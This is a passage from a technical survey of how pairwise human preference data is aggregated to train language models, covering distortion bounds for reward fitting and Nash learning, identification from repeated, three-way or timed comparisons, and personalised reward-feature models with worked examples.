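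Unanimity is more common when the "voters" are a few principles instead of many people, which is the case Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares responses according to written principles. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response may well be better on all three. A reward model that scores the other response higher is clearly wrong, and the error can't be justified by disagreement between people.

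The harm from a reversal also depends on how the developer uses the reward. Training a language model against the reward can magnify even a small gap, such as the 0.04 by which the near copy loses in the example. In the standard objective that Halpern and colleagues describe, a gap in reward multiplies the relative probability of two responses by e^(β × gap), where β sets how strongly training follows the reward. In the example, this multiplies c's probability relative to its copy by about 1.5 when β is 10, and by about 44 when β is 100.

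Larger errors can occur on responses unlike those in the training data. The fitted weights (0.42, 0.09) reverse the preference between c and its copy, and they do the same for any pair that differs in the same direction. Suppose a new answer is 10 units shorter and 5 units clearer than another. Everyone still prefers it, but the model predicts that only 2% of people will choose it. A few comparisons with differences that large in the training data would have corrected the weights.

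## What one comparison per person cannot reveal

The fit to the six answers went wrong even though it used everyone's preference on every pair, and developers usually know much less. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite the leaderboard LM Arena, which by January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Preference datasets also often omit who made each comparison, so developers have to treat each one as if it came from a different person. Collecting more of these comparisons gives a more precise estimate of how often one response beats another, but does not show why it wins that often.

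### Different populations, same answers

Suppose many people compare the same two responses, y and z, with the usual logistic noise. The table shows four possible populations.

| Population | Average preference for y | y wins | Same person gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Half prefer y by 3, half prefer z by 3 | 0 | 50% | 91% |
| Everyone prefers y by 0.07 | 0.07 | 51.7% | 50% |
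| 70% prefer y by 1, 30% prefer z by 4 | −0.5 | 51.7% | 71% |

Asking each person to make the same comparison twice distinguishes an indifferent population from an evenly divided one, which a single answer per person cannot do. Someone whose reward is 3 higher for one option picks that option with probability σ(3), or 95.3%, so they repeat their answer 0.953² + 0.047² = 91% of the time. An indifferent person repeats theirs 50% of the time.

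Both responses have the same average utility in these two populations, so a developer who only wants to maximise the average doesn't need the missing information, but other aims do require it. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving some people worse off would choose the first. Single comparisons don't reveal which response that is, because each wins half the time.

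*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the related problem that some apparent disagreement may come from people who had no clear preference but had to choose. Letting them report a tie would help separate indifference from real disagreement.

In the 70/30 population, a developer cannot even tell which response has the higher average utility. The average favours z by 0.5, but y wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 51.7% of comparisons. A population in which everyone slightly prefers y can produce the same win rate, so any method that chooses a response from this win rate alone will be wrong for one of the two populations.

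The cause is again the bend in the logistic curve. A preference of 4 moves a person's choice rate only about twice as far from 50% as a preference of 1 does. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with any curve that is not a straight line.

### How much average utility a method can lose

A method that sometimes picks the wrong response may still achieve reasonably high average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. They assume unlimited comparisons, utilities between 0 and 1, and Bradley–Terry noise, so that a person picks y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where a larger β means less noise.

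If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every comparison is a coin toss. Take β = 4, and suppose 17% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 83% give the special response 0 and all the others 0.1. The few people with a strong preference exactly balance the many with a weak one, so every response beats every other half the time. The special response has an average utility of 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of the others, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. If there are many responses, a method will almost never find it.

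Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lowest possible distortion. It treats training as a game between two versions of a language model. Both answer the same prompt, and the version whose answer people prefer wins. The method searches for a version that wins at least half the time against any other. It does not score responses, and it may choose among several at random, as a maximal lottery does.

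The guarantee holds because the trained version wins at least half the time against every alternative, including the version with the highest average utility, and because the logistic curve limits how far utilities can differ from what choice rates imply. Per unit of utility, the weakest preferences change choice rates the most, by β/4, and the strongest change them the least, by σ(β) − ½. The formula above is the ratio of these two numbers.

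Fitting a reward model gives a weaker guarantee. If the model can assign any score to each response, and training can change the language model without limit, this method produces the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the formula's value, and at least about β when β is large.

| β | Strongest possible preference decides the answer | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for reward fitting |
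|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% of the time | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% of the time | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | over 99.9% of the time | 5.00 | 25.00 |

These are worst cases, and a method with a good guarantee may not pick the best response. In the 70/30 population, Nash learning chooses y, just as reward fitting does, because y wins 51.7% of comparisons. If we rescale utilities to lie between 0 and 1, with β = 4, the average utility could be 0.175 for y and 0.3 for z, so choosing y would lose a factor of 1.7. But the 70% could equally have utilities of 1 for y and 0.75 for z, instead of 0.25 and 0. They would make the same choices, but the factor would be only 1.2. Distortion therefore depends on where each person's utility scale starts, which we cannot learn from comparisons.

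In practice, developers limit how far training can move a language model from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of reward fitting can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and one person in 4,000 assigns utility 1 to response b and 0 to all other responses. Everyone else assigns 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b. The average utility of a is about 400 times that of b. But if nearly all the comparisons involve c, the fitted scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Both almost always lose, but b gets the higher score because the few people who prefer it make it win slightly more often.

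This does no harm if the language model can produce c, which has the highest score. If the starting model almost never produces c, and training cannot change that, the model has to choose between a and b, and it chooses b. Nash learning compares a and b directly, and a wins 73% of the time.

The example requires the compared responses to be very different from those the model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the compared responses match the model's. If developers do not draw the two responses in a pair independently, the distortion of reward fitting has no limit for a given β. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for LM Arena, which fits the same model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked language models more often.

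### What linear utilities add

Gölz and colleagues allow any utilities, so a person's opinion of one response can't be predicted from their opinion of another. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume instead that each person scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. They also assume that people answer without error, that everyone's weight vector has length one, and that the developer can find a pair of responses whose features differ in any chosen direction. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to identify the average weight vector, and therefore the response with the highest average utility.

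The method asks each person about one random direction. It records the direction if the person prefers more of it, and zero otherwise. If we could ask one person about every direction, her records would average to a vector that points along her weights, because the parts perpendicular to them cancel. This vector has the same length for everyone, which is 1/π when there are two features. Suppose 60% of people have the weights (1, 0) and 40% have (0, 1). The records average to about (0.19, 0.13), and multiplying by π gives (0.6, 0.4), the average weight vector. The number of people needed to estimate this average grows in proportion to the number of features divided by the square of the permitted error.

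The result is compatible with the finding that single comparisons cannot reveal average utility, because it assumes that every weight vector has length one. Noise does not explain the difference, since Ge and colleagues extend their result to Bradley–Terry answers. Suppose y has one more unit of a single feature than z, and 70% of people give that feature a weight of +1 while 30% give it −4. Scaling the weights to length one turns them into +1 and −1, with an average of +0.4, so the method picks y. This scaling treats everyone's preferences as equally strong overall. Gölz and colleagues count the stronger preferences of the 30%, which makes the average −0.5 and favours z.

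Linearity can help even without equal lengths if the noise is exactly logistic, because a developer can then estimate the average weight from comparisons of very similar responses, as in the 60/40 population. In the 70/30 population, if two responses differed by only a tenth of a unit, the one with more of the feature would win 48.8% of the time, slightly less than half because the average weight is negative. But a developer would need about 7,000 answers to distinguish 48.8% from an even split with reasonable confidence, and people may not answer near-ties as the formula predicts.

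The average alone does not show how much people differ. If half the population has one weight vector and the other half has its opposite, every question splits 50/50, whatever the vector is. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person, on different pairs, identify the whole distribution of weights. One answer per person determines the average of any quantity that changes sign when the signs of all a person's weights are flipped, such as a single weight or its cube. The square of a weight doesn't change sign, so one answer per person cannot determine its average. But a square is the product of two quantities that change sign, and two answers from the same person determine the average of such products.

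Identification assumes data from an unlimited number of people, and the number needed in practice can be enormous. Measuring how much utilities vary takes two comparisons per person and roughly as many people as measuring the average. Measuring whether the distribution is lopsided is harder. With two comparisons per person, Ge and colleagues' bound on the number of people needed grows with the eleventh power of the number of features. For the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, that is more than 10³¹. With three comparisons per person, the bound grows only with the square, which is about 590,000 before allowing for the required accuracy. These are upper bounds, so better methods may need fewer people.

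One answer per person can also identify the distribution if people report whether they strongly prefer a response. This works for almost any definition of "strongly", but everyone has to use the same one.

### Asking about three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) study linear utilities with Bradley–Terry noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, they also find that one pairwise comparison per person cannot show whether people are indifferent or divided. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises their argument that binary labels mix the preferences of different groups, and that nobody can separate them without further assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking about three responses at once.

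For example, a third response, m, could have features halfway between those of y and z. In the evenly divided population, half the people then score y, m and z at 3, 1.5 and 0, and the other half score them at 0, 1.5 and 3. People still split 50/50 on every pair. But when they choose the best of all three, they pick m only 17.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% in a population where everyone is indifferent. One anonymous choice among three responses per person is therefore enough to tell the two populations apart, as it was when a second bus was added to the choice of transport.

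Halpern and colleagues report a similar result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2025), in which asking people to choose the best of three responses identifies nearly everything about the population under suitable conditions. A full ranking of three provides more information, because it contains three comparisons by the same person. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' result about two pairs, since both kinds of data record how one person's opinions of different responses relate to each other, which single anonymous pairs do not.

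### Repeating the same question

Aiyer and Shao want to rank language models by average utility, and ask how many times each person must compare the same two models on the same task. They assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, with Bradley–Terry noise of known strength. They make no assumption about how a person's utilities for different items are related.

Two answers per person separate the populations in the table above, but not every pair of populations. Suppose that in one population, 80% of people pick y with probability 60% and the other 20% pick it with probability 10%. In a second population, 80% pick y with probability 40% and the other 20% pick it with probability 90%. In both populations, 29% of people pick y twice, 29% pick z twice, and 42% pick each once. But the average preference favours z by 0.12 in the first population and y by 0.12 in the second. A third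 answer would separate them, because 17.3% of people would pick y three times in the first and 19.7% in the second.

With d answers per person, a developer can learn the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, where p is a person's probability of picking y. But the person's preference is ln(p/(1 − p)), which no finite sum of powers of p matches exactly. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of answers per person must therefore grow with the logarithm of one over the smallest gap in average utility between two models, and that this many is enough. Each halving of the gap adds roughly the same number of answers.

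One of their methods replaces each person's preference with a simple estimate. If someone picks y in W of d answers, the estimate is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W)).

Averaged over the 70/30 population, this gives 0.03 with one answer per person and 0.05 with two, which wrongly ranks y above z. The average turns negative with five answers and reaches −0.13 with ten, still far from the true −0.5. It improves slowly because someone who prefers z by 4 picks it almost every time, so their answers are hard to tell from those of someone who prefers it by 3 or 5. The logarithm describes how the number of repeats grows, but the number itself also depends on how noisy the answers are.

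Another method randomly varies how many times each person answers. Most people answer once or twice, a few answer many times, and the later answers get extra weight to make up for their rarity. In simulations with five models, the method averaged between 1 and 2.24 answers per person. The number of people required grows with one over the square of the gap.

Ge and colleagues need only two answers because, with linear utilities, an answer about one pair also provides information about every other pair. They also assume that answers contain no noise, so asking the same question twice would add nothing. For Aiyer and Shao, noise makes repetition useful because repeated answers reveal how strongly a person prefers y. However, independent repeats may be hard to collect because a person who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it. Tversky mixed other gambles into his experiment for this reason.

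### Timing the answers

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) recover the average preference from one anonymous answer per person by also recording how long each answer took. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option over the other accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence accumulate faster, so the person decides sooner. The choices alone, without the times, follow the Bradley–Terry model.

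In the 70/30 population, this model predicts that answers favouring z take 29% less time on average than answers favouring y, because most answers favouring z come from people with a strong preference. If everyone preferred y by 0.07, both answers would take equally long. Response times therefore distinguish the two populations, which choices alone cannot do.

Echenique and colleagues give each answer a weight that depends only on its response time, with much larger weights for fast answers. Answers for y count as positive and answers for z as negative. They prove that the average of these signed weights converges to the population's average preference as the number of people grows, for any distribution of preferences within a bounded range. With linear utilities, the same approach recovers the population's average vector of utility weights.

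The main result assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which the method estimates from how rare very fast answers are. If some annotators are more cautious, they will take longer, and their preferences will look weaker than they are. Reading time is also a problem, because annotators may spend much longer reading two chatbot answers than choosing between them. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

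In tests on simulated data and on real choices between payments at different times, their method did about as well as one that knew the threshold. A method that used only choices kept a bias that more data did not remove. Standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times, so nobody has tested the method on them. The kidney participants answered more slowly when they departed from their usual choice on one divisive pair. This fits the basic idea, since people with weak preferences should both answer more slowly and change their answers more often.

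*ResponseRank* (2025) makes the weaker assumption that faster answers are a sign of stronger preferences, and it does not model the full distribution of response times.

### One policy for several types of user

Even with more knowledge of a population, someone must still decide what a single language model should do for it. Shirali and colleagues divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and argue that the model should maximise the average reward. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards does not change that type's choices, so they look for a target that does not depend on such constants. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type does depend on them, and so does maximising the product of everyone's rewards. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards meet the requirement, and the average is the weighted sum that counts everyone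 equally.

This argument is about what choices can reveal, so it does not show that protecting the worst-off is a bad aim. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of target is a social question and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Direct preference optimisation follows the Borda order instead of the average, so its result depends on which responses the developer compares. Shirali and colleagues tested how often this could matter on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards estimated from each group's answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. The options were survey answers rather than chatbot responses, but the results show that the problem can arise without unusual preferences.

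If the dataset links two answers by the same person, a developer can partly correct the training objective. The population's choice rate is approximately

σ(m) + ½σ″(m) × V,

where m is the average difference in reward, V is its variance across people, and σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. Ordinary training ignores the variance term. In the 70/30 population, m is −0.5 and V is 5.25. Without the variance term, the formula predicts that y will win 37.8% of comparisons. With it, the prediction is 52.9%, close to the true 51.7%.

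But the developer must estimate V from the paired answers, and Shirali and colleagues do this by assuming that the logistic curve is nearly straight over the range of people's preferences. In this example, their method estimates V as 1.9 instead of 5.25, and the resulting prediction is only 43.3%. In their simulation, making the correction stronger than the theoretically recommended value brought the model closer to the best policy.

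If a representative of every type labels every pair, training can find the best policy exactly. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the odds that everyone picks y, as opposed to everyone picking z, are e raised to the sum of the types' reward differences between y and z. Dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average reward difference.

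However, most of the data go unused. Suppose there are ten equally common types, of which seven prefer y by 1 and three prefer z by 4. The average preference is −0.5, as in the 70/30 population, but all ten types give the same answer in only about one in 10,000 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference models must discard disagreements to reliably find the best policy.

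The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH data with three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For Llama-3-8B trained directly on the labels, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they sampled answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. The comparison shows that unanimous labels are more informative, but doesn't account for the extra work of collecting them.

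For practical use, Shirali and colleagues suggest a method that uses every answer, including the disagreements. A developer trains a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averages the models' scores, and uses the averages to relabel the data before training a single policy. However, the developer has to know each annotator's type and have enough answers from each type to fit its reward.

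## Personal weights on shared features

A developer can use everyone's answers to train one shared set of features, then fit each person's own weights on those features, instead of fitting a separate reward model for each type of annotator. The reward is still a weighted sum of the features. Because the features are already trained, a new person needs to give only enough answers to fit a few dozen weights.

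Three teams proposed this design at about the same time. Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind analyse it most fully and call it the reward-feature model.

### Learning the features and the weights

In the reward-feature model, person h gives a response x, taken together with its prompt, the score

r_h(x) = w_h·φ(x).

A language model computes φ(x). Its last layer produces d numbers instead of the single score of an ordinary reward model. In most of the experiments below, everyone shared the roughly two billion parameters of Gemma 1.1 2B, and each person had 32 weights. The method has four steps:

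1. The developer collects comparisons and records an anonymous code for the annotator who made each one.
2. Training fits the features and all the annotators' weights together. Each comparison adds the usual logistic loss, computed with the weights of the annotator who answered.
3. The developer freezes the features.
4. A newcomer compares some pairs of responses, and a logistic regression on the feature differences finds the newcomer's weights.

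Recording who answered changes which features the model can learn. Suppose one annotator likes long answers and another likes short ones. In a shared model, their choices largely cancel. In the reward-feature model, the first annotator can have a positive weight on length and the second a negative one. Their opposing choices then both help the network learn to tell long answers from short ones.

The second step is the difficult one because features and weights multiply each other, which makes the loss non-convex, so training can settle on a poor solution. Once the features are frozen, fitting a newcomer's weights is a convex problem. The developer also has to choose d, the number of features. A model with too few features cannot represent the ways in which people differ, while one with too many can turn into a separate reward model for each annotator, with features that are little use to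 anyone else.

### More annotators or more answers from each

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss across the whole population. Suppose m randomly drawn annotators each answer n comparisons, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

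V_within measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. Only V_within is divided by n, so extra answers from the same people cannot reduce the uncertainty about people who were never asked. The table shows the bound for V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and a probability of 95%.

| Annotators | Answers from each | Total answers | Largest gap in loss |
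|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |

For a fixed number of answers, the bound is smallest with one answer per annotator. This suggests spending a labelling budget on as many annotators as possible, provided that recruiting a new annotator costs no more than getting another answer from an existing one. One answer is still not enough to learn what a person wants, because a newcomer to the reward-feature model has 32 unknown weights and many weight vectors are consistent with any single choice.

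The advice cannot apply literally to training the reward-feature model either. If each annotator gave one answer, training could fit that answer by adjusting the annotator's own weights, with almost any features. Barreto and colleagues connect the bound to newcomers by treating weight fitting as part of the model. For each person, the model first collects some extra answers and fits the weights, then makes the prediction that counts. If it needs 30 extra answers, "one answer per annotator" becomes 31, and 10,000 answers cover about 320 people.

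A second version of the bound covers the model that training selects, instead of one fixed in advance. It also depends, but only logarithmically, on the number of models training could choose from. Models with personal weights form a larger set than models with shared ones, so they need more data. The extra data may be worthwhile when people disagree, because a personal model can then reach a lower loss, but a shared model is better if everyone agrees, since personal weights wouldn't improve the predictions.

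### Tests on simulated users

All the users in Barreto and colleagues' experiments were simulated. In the main experiments, each user either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs, or how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. On average, a user liked 70% of the properties. The reward-feature model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features from the users' choices. Training used 60 users, and the test used 500 others. A reward model with shared weights correctly predicted 62.6% of the test users' choices. The table shows the accuracy of the reward-feature model.

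| Answers from each newcomer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

With five answers or fewer, personal weights did worse than shared ones. The fit uses only the newcomer's own answers, so it includes no information about what most people like. Starting from a population distribution of weights, as Revelt and Train did for electricity customers, should help. With ten answers or more, personal weights were clearly better. The simulated users answered without noise, so a model with the right features and weights could have reached 100%. The remaining errors at 90 answers must come from imperfect features or weights.

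Training also used far more labels per person than most contributors to preference datasets provide. The 60 annotators gave 192,000 labels, or about 3,200 each.

Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal weights to the features of the ordinary reward model, to test whether the features need to come from a model trained with information about who gave each answer. With ten answers from each newcomer, this reached 62.9%, compared with 70.5% for the reward-feature model. Features trained on pooled choices may have lost the distinctions on which people disagree. But some of the difference could arise because each newcomer's ten answers had to determine 1,024 weights, one for each of the ordinary model's features, instead of 32.

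Another approach puts a new user's earlier choices in a language model's prompt instead of fitting weights. With ten such examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, predicted the simulated users' choices no better than chance. Tastes for adverbs and alliteration may be unusually hard for a language model to guess. When the simulated user preferred the more helpful response, the two models were right 62% to 64% of the time, but Gemini did about as well without any examples.

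Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a very simple kind of transformer cannot always learn a newcomer's weights from examples, even with unlimited choices. For each choice, it subtracts the rejected response's features from the chosen response's. It then averages these differences and applies one fixed linear map to the result. Suppose there is one feature and the two responses always differ by 1. People with weights of 1, 2 and 4 then produce averages of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. A map that is right for the first person estimates the other two weights as 1.6 and 2.1. Logistic regression on the same choices would recover all three, because it accounts for the nonlinear relation between weights and choice probabilities. The theorem covers a single-layer transformer, so it does not support the paper's broader claim that even expressive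 transformers must fail when given only choices.

In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues treated existing reward models as users. Each had learned from real people's comparisons but represented a group's pooled preferences. They trained on all but one of these models, fitted weights for the remaining one from 50 answers, and repeated this for each model. They also removed examples on which two or fewer of the models disagreed with the majority. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or beat both shared weights and personal weights on ordinary features. The preferences in this experiment are closer to real ones than a preference for adverbs is, but the experiment still does not test predictions about individual people.

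### Mixtures, free weights and ideal points

Other teams give each person a few numbers too, but they restrict those numbers in different ways.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a small set of base rewards and describe each person as a mixture of them. The personal weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. A person can still dislike something that others like if one of the base rewards is low for it. In the 60/40 population, where people have a weight of +2 or −2 on one feature, base rewards of 2φ and −2φ represent everyone. A mixture of 75% and 25% gives a reward of φ, which describes someone with a milder preference. But these base rewards cannot represent a newcomer with a weight of 4, because no mixture of them has a weight above 2.

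The restriction reduces expressive power only slightly if the developer knows the range of people's weights. With d features, d + 1 suitable base rewards are enough to represent every weight vector within any bounded range. In practice, though, training fits the base rewards to the annotators, and a newcomer's weights may fall outside the range that mixtures of those rewards can represent. If every base reward ranks one response above another, every mixture does too, regardless of the newcomer's answers.

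*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows any weight, positive or negative, as the reward-feature model does. Its method, PReF, only discourages very large weights with a penalty. Barreto and colleagues suggest that a developer could easily add features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. If the developer did so, a user's choices could lead to a negative weight on accuracy, unless the developer fixed that weight for everyone.

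The choices also do not determine a unique set of features. Suppose a person's weights on two features, φ₁ and φ₂, are 3 and 1. Using the sum and difference of the features instead, with weights of 2 and 1, gives the same score, since 2(φ₁ + φ₂) + (φ₁ − φ₂) = 3φ₁ + φ₂. Everyone's weights can be converted in the same way, so no number of comparisons could tell the two versions apart. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that any invertible mixing of the features has this property. A single learned feature may therefore not be a criterion that people actually use.

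PReF also chooses the questions that it asks a newcomer. It keeps a matrix

H = Σ σ′(w·d)dd^T + βI,

where d is the feature difference in each earlier question, w is the current estimate of the weights, σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, and β is the strength of the penalty. H is large in directions that earlier questions covered well. PReF then looks for a pair whose difference d makes d^T H⁻¹ d as large as possible. After several questions about length, for example, it will tend to ask about something else. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen in this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

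Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from a different picture, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closest to it. This seems to abandon the weighted sum, since someone whose ideal answer has two examples will like neither zero nor four. But the squared distance contains a weighted sum. Let f(x) be the position of response x and aᵢ the ideal point of person i. If the reward is the negative of the squared distance, then

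rᵢ(x) = −‖f(x) − aᵢ‖² = −‖f(x)‖² + 2aᵢ·f(x) − ‖aᵢ‖².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. The first term depends on the response but not on the person, and the middle term is a weighted sum of the features with personal weights 2aᵢ. The ideal-point model is therefore a linear reward model with one additional feature, ‖f(x)‖², which has a weight of −1 for everyone.

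If answers differ only in their number of examples, a person whose ideal is two gives an answer with x examples the reward −x² + 4x, plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, answers with zero, two and four examples get 0, 4 and 0. For someone whose ideal is three, the reward is −x² + 6x, and the same answers get 0, 8 and 8. As in the random-coefficient logit, the squared term allows the middle answer to get the highest reward. But since everyone has the same weight on that term, the model cannot represent someone who wants either no examples or many. A model could represent that person if the weight on the squared term were also free to vary between people.

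Chen and colleagues restrict the ideal points further. In PAL-A, each person's ideal point is a mixture of a few prototypes, and a neural network maps the responses and ideal points into the space where the model measures distance. A second version, PAL-B, replaces the ideal point with a vector that depends on the prompt, and the reward is the product of this vector and the features of the response. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of their own form in which the base rewards have a particular structure.

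| Design | What each person has | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model and PReF | A weight of either sign on each feature | Any weighted sum of the shared features, including complete reversals |
| LoRe | Shares of the base rewards, adding up to one | Anything between the base rewards |
| PAL-A | Shares of the prototype ideal points, adding up to one | A single favourite region, with rewards that fall at the same rate for everyone |
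| PAL-B | Shares of prototype vectors that depend on the prompt | Anything between the prototypes for that prompt |

### Results with real people

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated users and real people. The table compares its accuracy for newcomers with that of a linear reward model that used shared weights and the same frozen embedding.

| Dataset | Newcomers | Answers from each | Shared weights | LoRe |
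|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 20 real | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users suited LoRe particularly well. Each one scored responses using a mixture of ten reward models, with non-negative weights that added up to one, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes.

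In the Reddit experiment, real people compared summaries of posts. LoRe's lead over shared weights fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each of the 20 training users supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, because the shared model improved much more than LoRe did. These users had each made about 4,000 comparisons, half of which were available for training, so the experiment doesn't show whether personal weights would still help if both models learned from all the available data.

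The largest gain with real people was on PRISM, where LoRe needed only about four answers from each new person to predict their preferences as accurately as those of the people it had trained on. However, a later retest found a preprocessing fault, so these figures may be wrong.

Most of the evidence for PReF comes from language models simulating users. Training it requires several people's judgments of the same pair of responses, which few datasets contain. PRISM has almost no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model add simulated judgments, about 50 for each prompt. On this data, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 80.2% of the time after a simulated new user had given ten answers. Responses that followed instructions written by the PRISM participants won 61.9% of the time. A language model, not the participants, judged both sets of responses.

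They also ran a study with 28 real volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights. In the last 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's ordinary response and a version adapted to those weights. The adapted version won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is direct evidence that real people liked the adapted responses, but it doesn't show that the adaptation had to be personal. If most of the volunteers liked shorter answers, for instance, a single change for everyone could have produced much of the gain. Comparing each volunteer's version with one adapted to the volunteers' average weights would test whether personal weights added to the gain.

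Chen and colleagues tested PAL on the Reddit summaries with simulated preferences. A majority of the users always preferred longer summaries, and a minority always preferred shorter ones. After ten answers from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of choices, compared with 55.4% for ordinary DPO. A few answers are enough to identify almost any user's preference here, because there are only two opposite preferences about one visible feature. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images, PAL was about 2% more accurate than PickScore, a shared reward model trained on the same choices. The two models also have different architectures, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from personal weights.

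### When users are too alike

Learning shared features depends on differences between annotators. Suppose every annotator weights length and clarity in the ratio 1 to 3. Their choices then depend only on length plus three times clarity. If one response is three units longer and one unit less clear than another, every annotator is indifferent between them. No number of their comparisons can teach a model to separate length from clarity. Adding annotators who only want short answers, with weights of (−1, 0), lets the model separate the two.

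*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem about a fixed group of users. In each round, the system offers a user some responses, records the user's choice, and refits the shared features and everyone's weights. Regret is the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked response is not the user's true favourite.

Let g be an error in the learned features of a response. The error changes the score by w·g for a user with weights w, so the average of (w·g)² over all users is zero only if the error affects nobody's score. Kang calls a population diverse if this average stays above some positive level for every error that would change the recommended responses enough to matter. This holds whenever the users' weight vectors span all the feature dimensions. In a diverse population, the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Without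 diversity, according to the theorem, the total regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Kang therefore describes diversity as both necessary and sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary may not apply to any cases. An error that affects nobody's score cannot change anybody's favourite response, so it causes these users no regret. Kang also assumes that the possible models form a closed and bounded set, and that in each model every user's favourite response scores higher than the next best by at least a fixed margin. These assumptions seem to rule out the borderline cases in which diversity could fail. A companion result about learning from a fixed dataset relies on the same assumptions and does not need diversity as a separate condition.

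Kang ran three simulations of a system with ten users, each with different settings and lasting 400,000 rounds. Total regret rose by less than 1% in the second half of each run. But all three runs used the same users, whose weights spanned all ten feature dimensions, so the results could not show what happens when users are too alike.

The case for diverse annotators is stronger when newcomers will use the system, a situation the theorem does not cover. If all the annotators weigh length and clarity in the same ratio, the system can serve them perfectly without separating the two. A newcomer who only wants short answers then needs a feature that the model did not need in order to fit the annotators' comparisons. Recruiting more annotators with the same ratio would not help this newcomer. The error bound might suggest that it would, but the bound applies to newcomers drawn from the same population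 as the annotators, and this one is not.

### Preferences outside the shared features

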